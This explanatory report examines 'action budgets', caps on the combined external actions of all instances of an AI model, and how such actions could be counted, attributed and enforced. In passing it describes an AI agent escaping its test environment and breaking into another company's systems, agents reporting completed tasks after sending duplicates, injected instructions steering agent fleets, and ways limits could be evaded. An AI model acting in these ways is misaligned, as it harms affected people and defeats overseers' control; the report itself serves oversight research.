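# Limits on the total number of external actions taken by all instances of an AI model

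## What is an action budget, and why limit actions instead of computing power or money?

An action budget limits how many times all the running copies of an AI model, taken together, may take a certain kind of external action, such as sending an email or making a payment, during a set period. No AI developer appears to have published such a limit for a whole model. Limits on single agents are more familiar, but by themselves they don't cap the total across all copies.

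Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents that write to its customers, and allows each agent 50 emails a day, or 50,000 in total. If the company starts another 1,000 agents, the total rises to 100,000, even though each agent is still within its limit of 50. Now suppose the company also sets an action budget of 20,000 emails a day for all agents combined. The total then can't exceed 20,000, however many agents the company runs. With 1,000 agents, each can send an average of 20 emails a day, and with 2,000, an average of 10.

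### The terms and the rule

An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one task or conversation. An agent is an instance, or several working together, with tools that let it act. A tool call is a request from the model to an outside program, such as "send this email". Many tool calls only read a file or run a search. An external action is one that changes something outside the system the agent runs in, such as sending a message, making a payment or releasing software. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) found that 22% of tool calls in 38,452 recorded agent runs on two public benchmarks had external effects, under a definition that also included deleting and updating records.

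A per-agent limit applies to each agent separately. Write nᵢₖ(t) for the number of external actions of kind k that instance i took in the W hours before time t. If every agent is a single instance, a per-agent limit of Lₖ requires nᵢₖ(t) ≤ Lₖ for each i, and N agents can reach a total of N × Lₖ. Nothing in the rule restrains N. Mohammadi observed the consequence in a simulated purchasing fleet, where every agent kept to its own limit and the fleet as a whole overran. An action budget bounds the sum instead:

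Σᵢ nᵢₖ(t) ≤ Bₖ, for every kind of action k and every time t

The sum has to include instances that have since shut down. Otherwise an operator (the business or person that builds and runs an agent on a developer's model) could reset the count by closing its agents and starting new ones. The period is a sliding window that covers the last W hours. If it were a calendar day, agents could send 20,000 emails just before midnight and 20,000 more just after. Each kind of action has its own limit, Bₖ, so agents cannot make extra payments by sending fewer emails.

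Parts of this idea appear in *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1 for irreversibility. When an agent's running total reaches a limit set by its commander, the agent pauses until a human authorises it to continue. A collective budget also limits the total for the whole formation. In the paper's worked example, eight surveillance drones have 5 units each but only 25 between them, so they cannot all use up their individual allowances, which add up to 40. If every score were 1, the total would equal the number of tool calls.

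Mohammadi measures the running balance in expected losses and sets a budget for each agent, for its workflow and for the organisation that owns it. An action budget for a whole model would be broader than either scheme because it would cover every operator's agents at once, but it would count actions, which are a cruder unit.

### Why the total matters now

The two kinds of limit differ little for a company with ten agents. In September 2026, two AI developers described much larger groups of agents.

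Anthropic asked its model Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the search took 949 agent sessions and ran for 21.5 hours without human input. Agents opened new tasks as they went, so fewer than 949 may have been running at once. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 concurrent agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, about 88 hours after the first agents started. If each of those agents had had an email tool and the hypothetical limit of 50 emails a day, together they could have sent about 1.8 million emails in that time.

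The published account reports no external actions by these agents. They worked in isolation, with a cached copy of the internet and the ability to run code. They exchanged 2.7 million messages only with one another, so those messages don't count as external actions. The Claude agents finished by filing 19 reports for human review, and The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) notes that human scientists did all the laboratory experiments. These two cases are good evidence that one company can run thousands of agents with "only high-level direction from our scientists", as Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) puts it, but not that such fleets already take external actions at that scale.

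The better evidence on how much agents act comes from data on their tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something). Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The increase is clear, but both figures are based on downloads, and a downloaded tool may go unused. Stein's action category also includes editing files, much of which happens only on the user's own machine, so the share of external actions must be lower than 65%.

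Agents in a fleet also behave more alike than unrelated people do. Mohammadi looked at benchmark runs in which agents with different tasks came across the same instruction, hidden in material they had to read. On average, an instruction produced the same external action in 84% of runs, and the least effective instruction did so in 48%. Per-agent limits are safest when agents reach them at different times and for different reasons, but a shared trigger can push most of a fleet towards those limits in the same hour.

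### Limiting actions without judging motives

The main argument for counting actions is that no test can yet establish what aims a trained model has, or whether it will behave the same way with real tools and thousands of copies as it did in tests. A safeguard that depends on the model having good aims therefore depends on an unverified assumption.

A limit on the number of actions does not depend on that premise. A counter outside the model adds one each time an email is sent and blocks the 20,001st. It works the same way whether the model is pursuing its own aim, has misread its instructions, or has been hijacked by a criminal. The model must not be able to alter the counter, which is a demanding requirement, but one that applies to ordinary software and its permissions.

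Stein gives a reason to think this is a sensible place to intervene. An agent's tendency to misbehave comes from its underlying model, but whether that tendency leads to a harmful act depends on the tools it has. Agents that deleted live databases, for example, could do so because they had tools for modifying them. Stein adds that many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one widely used model spreads to every agent built on it. This favours a limit on the whole model over a limit on each operator, because a single faulty update could reach five hundred operators at once, even if each kept its own agents within modest bounds.

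However, an AI can cause some harm without taking any external action in the sense used here, so a limit on actions such as emails and payments would not prevent it. As Stein notes, a misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its user, who may then act on what it wrote.

### Computing power and money

Computing power and spending, which developers already meter, are poor indicators of how many external actions a model takes.

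Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that are often shorter than a word. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model, or $50 per million tokens. At that price, a short email of 200 tokens costs one cent. The table gives rough costs at the same price for the two searches and for a million such emails.

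| Work | Tokens | Cost at $50 per million tokens | External actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes search | about 130 billion | about $6.5 million | none reported |
| DNA database search | 215.6 million | about $10,800 | none reported |
| One million short emails | 200 million | $10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The prices are only illustrative, since OpenAI used an unreleased model for the mathematics and Anthropic used its own model for the DNA search. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes work in the "millions of dollars". An agent also uses tokens to read and plan before it writes, so a carefully composed email might cost several cents. But if an agent mails the same text to a long list, the cost of writing it is incurred only once.

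The DNA search and the million emails in the last two rows take about the same computing power and cost about the same money, so any limit on either quantity that permits the search also permits roughly a million emails. To hold the emails to 20,000 a day through spending alone, a developer would have to cap the model's entire daily use at $200, and the DNA search would then have taken almost eight weeks. An action budget of 20,000 emails a day would have set the same limit on emails without slowing the search.

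That selectivity is also a limitation. A limit on emails offers little protection if 10,000 agents might work out among themselves how to make a new weapon or break encryption, because they could send the dangerous result in a single message. Limits on computing power at least affect how much thinking the agents can do. The argument for counting actions applies to harm that grows with the number of actions. For other harms, an action budget can at best supplement limits on computing power.

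A spending limit can restrict either what an operator pays to run the model or what the agents themselves pay out. For payments, the second kind is probably better than a limit on the number of actions, since one transfer of $5 million matters more than a thousand transfers of $5. But it doesn't restrict actions such as sending an email, deleting a record or releasing software, which may move no money.

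### Unequal actions

The first objection to action budgets, illustrated by the $5 million transfer, is that actions differ enormously in their consequences. Mohammadi gives the example of purchasing, where a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract leave the buyer with very different losses after it has recovered what it can. If each counts as one action, a limit high enough for drafts would allow too many contracts, while a limit strict enough for contracts would leave the agents hardly able to work.

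Separate budgets for separate kinds of action help with this, because contracts can have a small Bₖ and draft orders a large one. They do not remove the problem, because actions of the same kind can differ in harm. One email confirms a meeting, and another carries a forged invoice. If hₖ is the most harm that one action of kind k can do, the total harm from counted actions is at most the sum of Bₖ × hₖ over all kinds. The budget gives real protection where hₖ is small, as with a routine reminder to a customer, but it does not cap the harm where hₖ has no ceiling, as with a payment of any size. A model with bad aims could also use its whole allowance on the most damaging actions available, and the count would look normal.

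First, a count is simple to audit. An auditor who wants to know whether a model's agents sent more than 20,000 emails yesterday can count the emails in the developer's log and compare the total with the records of the email providers that received them. The auditor doesn't have to judge the model or how much any one email mattered.

The alternative, charging each action according to its likely harm, is much harder to audit. In Mohammadi's scheme, the charge for an action is the loss that would remain after all refunds, cancellations and recoveries, estimated at a chosen level of confidence. Two competent auditors could disagree about this forecast. An error in it can also let losses exceed the limit without showing in the ledger, which happened in 32% of runs of the simulated purchasing fleet when charges were set at half their proper level.

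This reply seems right, but it is only a weak reason to prefer counts unless actions of one kind are fairly alike. It also assumes that two auditors with the same log would arrive at the same number, when one could count an email to 500 recipients as one action and the other as 500.

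## Which actions can be counted?

An action budget needs a unit that two people reading the same log would count in the same way. Calls to a single-purpose tool usually work as this unit. For example, each call to an email tool sends one email and leaves one entry in the log. Calls that use a web browser or run a program the agent wrote don't work, because one call can take any number of external actions. How much a budget could cover therefore depends on which tools agents use and what they do with them.

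### How often agents act

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other businesses run its Claude models. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It also judged that about 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way.

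If those figures are right, a budget for irreversible actions would cover only about 8,000 of the nearly one million calls in this sample. The 0.8% leaves out external actions that can be reversed, such as a purchase that the buyer can return. Mohammadi's 22% is for external effects, but it comes from benchmark runs. Neither number measures how often agents in real use change something outside their own system.

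The 0.8% figure is also sensitive to small labeling errors. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying calls, although they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. If 1% of the calls that Claude judged reversible were in fact irreversible, the true share would be about 1.8%. The figure for human involvement is biased upward, because Claude was nearly always right when it found no human in the loop but sometimes found one who wasn't there. That makes 73% an upper bound, so at least about 27% of the calls ran with no human involved. Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest to 67% on highly complex ones.

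Because the researchers sampled calls rather than agents, agents that make many calls count for more in the results. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the sample. The share of irreversible calls can also be small even when their number is large. For example, if a coding agent edits files 199 times and then emails its client, only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, but it sends an email every time it runs.

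Anthropic also had no reliable way to group separate API calls into sessions. Emails can be totaled without knowing how many agents sent them, but without sessions it's hard to tell two emails from two attempts at the same email. The company also couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were safety tests. Its data recorded what Claude requested, and some of those requests probably changed nothing in the outside world.

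The rise in action tools that Stein found came mainly from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. A narrow tool does one job on one service, such as transferring a cryptocurrency. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act as well as read.

Downloads are a rough guide to how much agents use tools, partly because developers publish the tools in bundles. These bundles are called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Stein found download figures for 3,854 of 19,388 servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool in the bundle. If a bundle contains nine tools that read email and one that sends it, each installation adds nine uses to the perception count and one to the action count, even if the agent only sends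 email. The figures also exclude tools that run on a remote server, and may mostly reflect developers trying tools out. The number of published servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but this is also weak evidence of how many payments agents made.

The trend is still a problem for counting actions by counting tool calls. Agents increasingly use general-purpose tools, and Stein acknowledges that the method can't classify what agents do with them.

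### Browsers and scripts

An agent with a browser looks at the page, then clicks and types much as a person would. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) includes a timeline of a 159-second session with 43 individual actions in 23 tool calls. At that pace, a day-long session would contain about 23,000 clicks, keystrokes and similar steps. Neither count gives the number of external actions, since all 43 steps might go into filling in one form, or a single click on "Send" might deliver a message to 500 people.

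A model can take more steps and get less done. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 50 desktop tasks at different levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, the model took an average of 56.0 steps and scored 33.6%. At medium effort, it took 32.5 steps and scored 57.6%. Many of the extra steps were repeated failures, such as attempts to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. A limit on steps would therefore have restricted the low-effort setting more, despite its lower score.

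Scripts raise a similar problem, though it has a partial solution. Anthropic's developer guide *Programmatic tool calling* describes how Claude can write a short program that calls other tools, for example to look up the expenses of 20 employees. Each time the program calls a tool, it pauses, and the API issues a separate record that identifies the program. Each call also counts towards the usual rate limits. If a program sent 10,000 emails through an email tool, the log would contain 10,000 entries.

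But if the agent's program can reach the internet and has the password to a mail server, it can send the same 10,000 emails without calling the email tool, and the developer's log may show only that the agent ran some code once. So bundling doesn't distort the count as long as every action still goes through a tool that records it.

An operator could require this by giving agents narrow tools for anything that leaves the system and blocking other routes out. Stein notes that narrow tools are also easier to govern, because the purpose of a cryptocurrency transfer tool is plain, whereas a browser can download a necessary file or a piece of malware. But many websites have no narrow tool, which is why operators give agents browsers in the first place.

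### Choosing a unit

Even when a log records every step, someone has to decide which steps count. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had to decide this for *R³-Bench*, which tests how well models use a limited number of actions. An agent gets six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning and one shared budget of actions for all of them. In the main comparison, budgets ranged from 1 to 32 actions, so the rules for counting actions made a real difference to what an agent could do.

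The limit applies to commands, as parsed by the software running the test, rather than to the model's turns, because one turn can contain several commands or none. A command counts as one action if it does any computing, such as running a program, compiling code or searching a text. Looking at a file, saving one or writing down an answer doesn't count. A command that combines counted and uncounted operations counts as one action. A command that fails or times out still counts, but one that the software blocks before it runs does not. After reaching the limit, the agent can still write down answers it already has, but cannot compute anything more.

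Much of this would also apply to an action budget. The software does the counting, so the total doesn't depend on how the model describes its own work. The rules specify in advance how to handle awkward cases, such as failed and mixed commands. An agent that reaches the limit can also stop in an orderly way, which matters more for a half-completed order than for a maths problem.

In *R³-Bench*, a command counts as one unit regardless of how many computing operations it contains, so a program that performs a million calculations counts the same as one that adds two numbers. That is tolerable in a benchmark, but the same rule would be disastrous for email, because an agent could send a million messages with one command and use only one unit.

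The benchmark would also have to count different steps. Wang and colleagues wanted to limit computation, so they counted calculations against an agent's budget but not the delivery of its answers. An action budget limits what leaves the system, so it should count deliveries instead of calculations.

### Retries

When a request fails, most software tries again automatically. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes a request that passes through five layers of software, each of which makes three tries when the layer below fails. The database at the bottom can then receive 3⁵ = 243 requests for a single customer request. A counter placed at the database would record 243 actions when the agent attempted only one, which may have failed.

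Ignoring retries would be a mistake, though, because an action that timed out may still have happened. The mail server may have sent the message but failed to confirm it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a test with simulated faults in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a product announcement on LinkedIn and received a timeout. It checked the list of recent posts, then published again successfully. The original request went through late, 90 seconds into the run, so the announcement appeared twice. In a different run, GPT-5.4 mini sent a duplicate email after a server error. Both agents reported that they had completed their task.

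The LinkedIn agent meant to publish one post and published two. A budget that exists to limit effects on other people should count two.

Engineers commonly handle duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to every attempt at the same action. A platform that supports these keys carries out the action once and ignores repeats with the same label. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the software derives the key from the agent's identity, the kind of action, its content and the time period in which it falls. A counter could then count distinct keys instead of attempts.

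This mostly gives sensible counts. If two agents send a customer the same email, the keys differ and the count is two, which is correct because the customer receives two emails. But a retry that falls into the next period also gets a new key, so the counter would treat it as a new action and the platform might well carry it out again. On platforms that don't support keys, the software in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* checks whether an action has already succeeded before retrying it. A small chance of duplicates remains, as the LinkedIn agent found when it made a similar check by itself.

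A cautious rule would be to count one action per key where the platform supports keys, and one per attempt where it doesn't. An outage could then use up the day's email limit on messages that never arrive. For most purposes, that seems better than undercounting, where the log records 20,000 emails but customers have received 30,000.

Yaron Schneider raises a broader objection to counts of this kind in Agentic AI Foundation's *Per-action pricing is especially bad for AI agents*. Schneider argues that nobody knows in advance how many "actions" a task will take, because the software around an agent retries, saves its progress and splits up steps where the developer can't see it. Schneider imagines a company with 84 million billable actions in 500,000 agent runs, an average of 168 per run, and proposes that platforms charge for the run instead.

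Schneider is writing about billing, and much of the complaint doesn't apply to a limit on external actions. Saving progress wouldn't count, because it changes nothing outside the system. A run would also be a poor unit for limiting harm, since one run might send a single email and another ten thousand. But the point about prediction still applies. If an agent calls one tool today and fifteen tomorrow, an operator can't work out a sensible limit by reading the code, and would have to measure ordinary use for some time before setting one.

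### Units for messages, transactions and releases

A limit can be based on the number of messages or the number of recipients, and payments and software involve similar choices. The table lists the main units for three kinds of action. A commit is a saved change to a program's code, which may never reach a user.

| Kind of action | Possible unit | What the unit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Message sent | How many people receive it |
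| Message | Recipient | Mailing lists, where one address stands for many people |
| Transaction | Order placed | Whether the order went through, and its size |
| Transaction | Order executed | Cancelled and unfilled orders, which can still affect a market |
| Transaction | Value moved | Large numbers of tiny payments, and commitments that move no money yet |
| Software release | Commit | Whether the change was ever published, and how much it altered |
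| Software release | Release | How many machines install it |
| Software release | Machine reached | What the software can do on each machine |

For email, the recipient is clearly the better unit, and Microsoft already uses it for limits on its email service. A public post has no list of recipients, so the post itself is probably the only practical unit, even though a post may have anywhere from ten readers to ten million.

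No single unit is adequate for limiting transactions. The developer can count orders but, as Anthropic found with Claude's trades, may not know which ones went through, though the bank or exchange does. Value is a better measure for large transfers, but a thousand small payments to strangers may add little to the total. It therefore makes sense to limit both the number of transactions and their total value.

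Commits are the worst unit for limiting software actions. A coding agent may save its work dozens of times in an afternoon without publishing anything, so a limit on commits would mostly interrupt harmless work. The number of machines reached is a much better measure of the possible harm, but it is hard to count. The download counts that Stein used come from the two main public libraries of JavaScript and Python software, and they miss copies that companies store and install from their own servers. The number is also known only after the release, when it's too late to refuse permission. That leaves releases as the unit to limit, since permission can be refused beforehand. Downloads can then be used to check how far a release spread.

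### Tests for a countable action

Four tests help to separate actions that a budget can handle from those it can't.

1. The action is discrete. A card payment either happens or doesn't. Steering a drone, which Stein also classes as an action, is continuous, and any division of a flight into units would be arbitrary.

2. The action crosses a known boundary. Every email of a given company might have to pass through one mail server, for instance, where a counter can sit. If an agent's own program can reach the internet by another route, the boundary has a hole in it and the count is only a minimum.

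3. Someone other than the agent records it. The agents that posted or emailed twice reported a completed task, so their own reports would have given no hint of the duplicates. The platform's list of posts, or the recipient's inbox, would show both.

4. The action is hard to merge with others. Messages fail this test because an agent can address one message to 500 people. Recipients do much better, although mailing lists remain a weakness. Merging can happen innocently, as it does when a script saves time by handling many items at once, but a limit also gives people and models a reason to do it on purpose.

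Text messages and card payments pass all four fairly easily, as long as a payment limit also limits the value of the payments. A software release is discrete, and a public library records it, but one release can contain any number of changes. Browser clicks are discrete and the software can record them, but they don't work as a measure of external actions because most change nothing outside the browser and a few change a great deal.

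The result of a click may still be countable in another system's records. If an agent pays a bill through a bank's website, the developer's log may show only a click at a set of coordinates, but the bank records one payment, with an amount and a payee.

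## Who can see the actions of every instance, and who could enforce a limit?

No single party can see every external action that a model's instances take. The developer sees the actions requested in the model's output, and the operator sees what its own agents do. The platforms that receive the actions rarely know which model took them. Enforcing a limit on the total would mean combining these partial views, or relying on one and accepting that it misses some actions.

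### One email and its observers

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to tell a customer that a delivery will be late. The shop's software sends the order details to a model running on its developer's computers. The model replies with a tool call that contains the customer's address and the text of an email. The model's developer can log all of this, along with the time and the shop's account.

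The shop's software then handles the call. It might send the email immediately, hold it for an employee to approve, or discard it because the shop is only running a test. The developer doesn't see this step. The next request to the model usually includes the tool's reply, such as "message sent", but the shop's software supplies that reply, and test software can return a fake one. The developer can see more when it also supplies the software around the model. Anthropic, for example, can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its coding product.

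The shop knows what happened to the email because it controls the mail server, but it knows nothing about the emails that other operators' agents sent using the same model.

The customer's email provider can see the message and the domain that sent it. An ordinary email doesn't identify the model that wrote it, and few operators disclose this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that most don't disclose by default that they are AI.

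A regulator sees only what is public or what someone reports. Stein's survey of published tools, for example, fed into a trial monitoring project with the UK government's financial authorities. It could show that payment tools were spreading, but not whether any agent had called them.

| Party | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tool calls that its own service returns | Whether the operator carried them out, and copies that others run |
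| Operator | Actions its agents take through its systems | Every other operator's agents |
| Receiving platform | Actions that arrive, whoever sent them | Usually the model, and actions on other platforms |
| Regulator | Whatever companies publish or report | Everything else |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how hard it is for companies to connect what each of them sees. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the companies made the connection only when their investigations met. An email provider has little chance of tracing 20,000 routine emails a day to the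 developer of the AI that sent them.

If only the developer runs a model, the developer has the broadest view of the four, though still an incomplete one. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so three companies' logs would contain most of the tool calls those agents make.

### Identifiers for agents

Labeling the action itself is one way to combine the views. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching identifiers to an agent's outputs. In a request to another company's software, the identifier could be an extra line of text. It might state only that an AI was involved, or name the particular agent, its user and its developer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) adds that a company that receives an identifier should pass it on. For example, a bank carrying out an agent's transfer would also show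 the identifier to the payee.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes giving each instance a unique ID, then linking that ID to the verified identity of a person or company. An intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only for a purpose such as a legal claim. Existing login tokens each work with a single service, so they can't show that the agent that sent an email on one platform also made a payment on another, or that one agent started another.

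These proposals are mainly meant to find whoever is responsible for an action. Enforcing an action budget requires less information, because it only involves identifying which model took the action. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) discusses a hash of the model's weights, a short code computed from the numbers that make up the model. All agents from the same release share this code, so an investigator couldn't use it to single out one agent. But platforms could use it to count all the actions taken by those agents without learning who the users were.

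However, retraining a model even slightly changes the code, so one model could soon have thousands of codes. An email provider also can't compute the code from an email, so it would have to trust whoever attached the code. An operator whose model had nearly used up its budget would have a reason to leave the code off or attach a different one.

No general system of agent identifiers exists yet. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. An agent without a verified identity can misbehave and then present itself as a different agent.

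A government could act as the issuer. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for a national identity layer in China, in which an agent signs its actions with a private key and different parties hold parts of the information that links the agent to a person. A signed record would show which agent took an action. The design doesn't cover actions that bypass the signing system, so investigators would have to trace those by conventional evidence.

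The loss of privacy depends on how much each identifier reveals. A log of one person's agent could show where that person banks, shops and seeks medical advice, and a thief could use it to choose targets. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that reduced anonymity could deter whistleblowers. A label that named only the model would avoid most of these risks.

### Signed web requests

The scheme furthest along in practice is Web Bot Auth, which lets an automated program sign the requests it sends to websites. It works in four steps:

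1. The company that runs the program creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address.
2. The program signs each request with the private key and includes the web address and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. The website can then record, slow down or block requests according to the address behind them.

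A signature is much harder to fake than the name a program gives itself, which anyone can copy. But Meunier and Major (2026) explain in the draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, that a valid signature shows only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or which model it uses.

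The signer may not be the company that built the agent. The agents that Cloudflare's *The age of agents* calls "signed agents" get their signatures from the infrastructure or remote browser they use. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, reports that Amazon's AgentCore service signs browser traffic with its own key, though Amazon plans separate keys for customers. Agents from many operators, running on different models, can therefore look like one sender.

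A website would also have to count requests rather than signatures, because one signature can be used for several requests. A signature may cover only the website's domain, and anyone who observes such a signature can reuse it for other requests to that domain until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent that reached its limit could also abandon its web address and set up another. The protocol, which Meunier and Major designed for honest programs that want websites to recognise them, doesn't try to prevent this.

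A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), comes a little closer to an action budget. It lets an agent publish a card with its identity, purpose and "rate expectations". An operator could use that last field to announce how many requests to expect. The announced figure would limit requests only if someone enforced it, and it would apply to an agent rather than a model.

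Adoption is patchy in late 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some of its own agent's requests, calls the system experimental and advises websites to keep their older checks. A researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, quoted in Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026), said Meta began signing some requests from its Muse assistant around October 12. At the end of the month, the researcher was still seeing only "a relatively small number" of signed requests from Muse. Most web requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major caution that nothing can be inferred about a sender from a missing one.

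Many agents may never use a signed channel. Loosemore (2026) points out in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that some agents work inside a person's own browser or phone and may look to a website like an ordinary logged-in customer. Web Bot Auth also covers only web requests. The shop's email travels between mail servers, which use their own signatures to identify the sending domain.

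The protocol reveals little about individual users while each key belongs to a company, and the draft discourages keys tied to individuals. But this means a website can't tell one abusive user from everyone else who uses the same agent. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, introduced a "Hashed User ID" in November 2026 to solve this. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, the ID lets a website act against one account without affecting the agent's other users. To be useful, the ID presumably has to stay the same between visits, which would also let the website track one person's activity.

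Anonymous tokens are another compromise. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes Privacy Pass, in which an issuer gives out tokens that a website can verify but can't link to a person or an earlier visit. Cloudflare already handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for privacy services. In principle, a developer could issue 20,000 tokens a day for a model, and email providers could require one for each recipient. The providers would learn that an email was within the budget, but not which shop had sent it.

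That would suit an action budget better than any scheme based on identity. But every large email provider would have to recognise which senders were AI and demand tokens from them. The issuer also can't cancel tokens it has already handed out if the agents start to misbehave. Cloudflare itself worries that websites could use the same system to demand proof of other things, such as an approved device, and so shut out people who don't have one.

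### Payment networks

Payments are easier to attribute because card networks already link each card payment to an account. In October 2025, Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard on the Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay, two schemes that use the same signatures as Web Bot Auth to help merchants distinguish recognised shopping agents from unknown programs.

Recognizing an agent still doesn't identify the model it runs on. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent payments on blockchains, notes that a payment system may verify a key or an account without knowing whether the intended agent took the action or on whose behalf. A shopping company can switch its agent to a different model and keep the same key.

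These schemes also remain small. Rijo mentions the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands as a milestone, and in August 2026 Loosemore said autonomous payments were happening "at the margins". The additional loss of privacy is probably modest, since the network already knows the cardholder, but it would also learn which purchases a person had left to an AI.

A card network is well placed to count agents' payments because it processes them for every operator whose agents use its cards. It could limit the number and value of payments from all recognised agents, or from one company's agents. It wouldn't see bank transfers, cryptocurrency payments or payments on another network's cards.

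### Tracing an agent that doesn't identify itself

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an action back to the model without the operator's help. An investigator puts a distinctive phrase, such as the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19", in something the agent will read, then asks the developer to search its logs from a narrow period for that phrase. A match identifies the session and the account.

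The plain codes gave near-perfect detection when operators didn't try to avoid them. But an operator could filter out these odd codes, so for hostile cases the marker is a combination of features the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. Removing those features would also make the agent worse at its job.

This shows which developer's model was behind an incident, which signatures rarely do. It requires a deliberate search for each case, so it can't keep a running total, but it could help audit one. For example, an email provider might plant codes in its replies to a sample of suspicious messages, then check whether the developer had counted the original messages. This wouldn't work for agents that send bulk email and never read the replies.

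### Three hard cases

An agent may use models from two developers. Chocron and colleagues cite a case in which an attacker combined Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. In the furniture shop, one model might write the emails while a cheaper model from another company makes the calls that send them. The first developer would count no actions, because it would see text but no call to an email tool.

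If an action counts only against the limit of the model that makes the call, an operator can avoid that limit by having another model make the call. Counting the action against both models' limits is safer. Ten thousand emails would then count as 10,000 against each limit, which overstates the combined total but keeps either model from exceeding its own limit. However, only the operator knows that both models took part, so the rule would depend on operators reporting honestly.

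A model may also reach its users through several companies. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose a model is limited to 20,000 emails a day. Its developer counts 12,000 sent through its own service, and two cloud companies count 7,000 and 5,000 sent through theirs. The total is 24,000, which exceeds the limit even though each company's count is below it.

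This is a problem of contracts more than technology. The cloud companies could send the developer a running total of actions without revealing any customer's messages. They would need to count actions the same way, and they might object to telling a competitor how much business they do. But a developer that decides who may sell its model could make reporting a condition of selling it.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. When people run one on their own machines, no developer's service handles the tool calls, and nobody has a list of the copies. The tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose can still work when a hosting company serves the model, because that company can log each call against an account. The method doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model entirely on their own machines.

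Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computers could watch for very large deployments. That might reveal thousands of agents doing difficult research, but sending email takes too little computing power to stand out. A rented machine that produced 2,500 tokens a second would write a million 200-token emails in about 22 hours.

Receiving platforms can still limit what each account sends, whichever model wrote it, but they can't add up the actions of one open-weight model across all its users. A budget on total actions is therefore unworkable for open-weight models, and the realistic substitutes are limits on senders. A strict budget on hosted models could also push operators towards open-weight ones, so its benefit would depend partly on how much worse open-weight models are at the task.

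### Who could impose a limit

The developer could most directly see the actions of every instance and enforce a limit. Chan and colleagues describe real-time monitoring that would enforce "usage caps for particular users or agents" and flag when the combined activity of many agents passes a threshold. The developer could count calls to email tools without keeping the emails, which matters to business customers who pay for a service that stores nothing.

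The count would still be imprecise because operators define their own tools, and one called "notify" might send a single email or 500. Developers could require operators to declare what each tool does, and could check a sample against the operators' mail records. Developers also have a commercial reason not to start enforcing a limit, because customers who reach it may move to a competitor. They might therefore accept a rule that applies to all developers more readily than adopt one alone.

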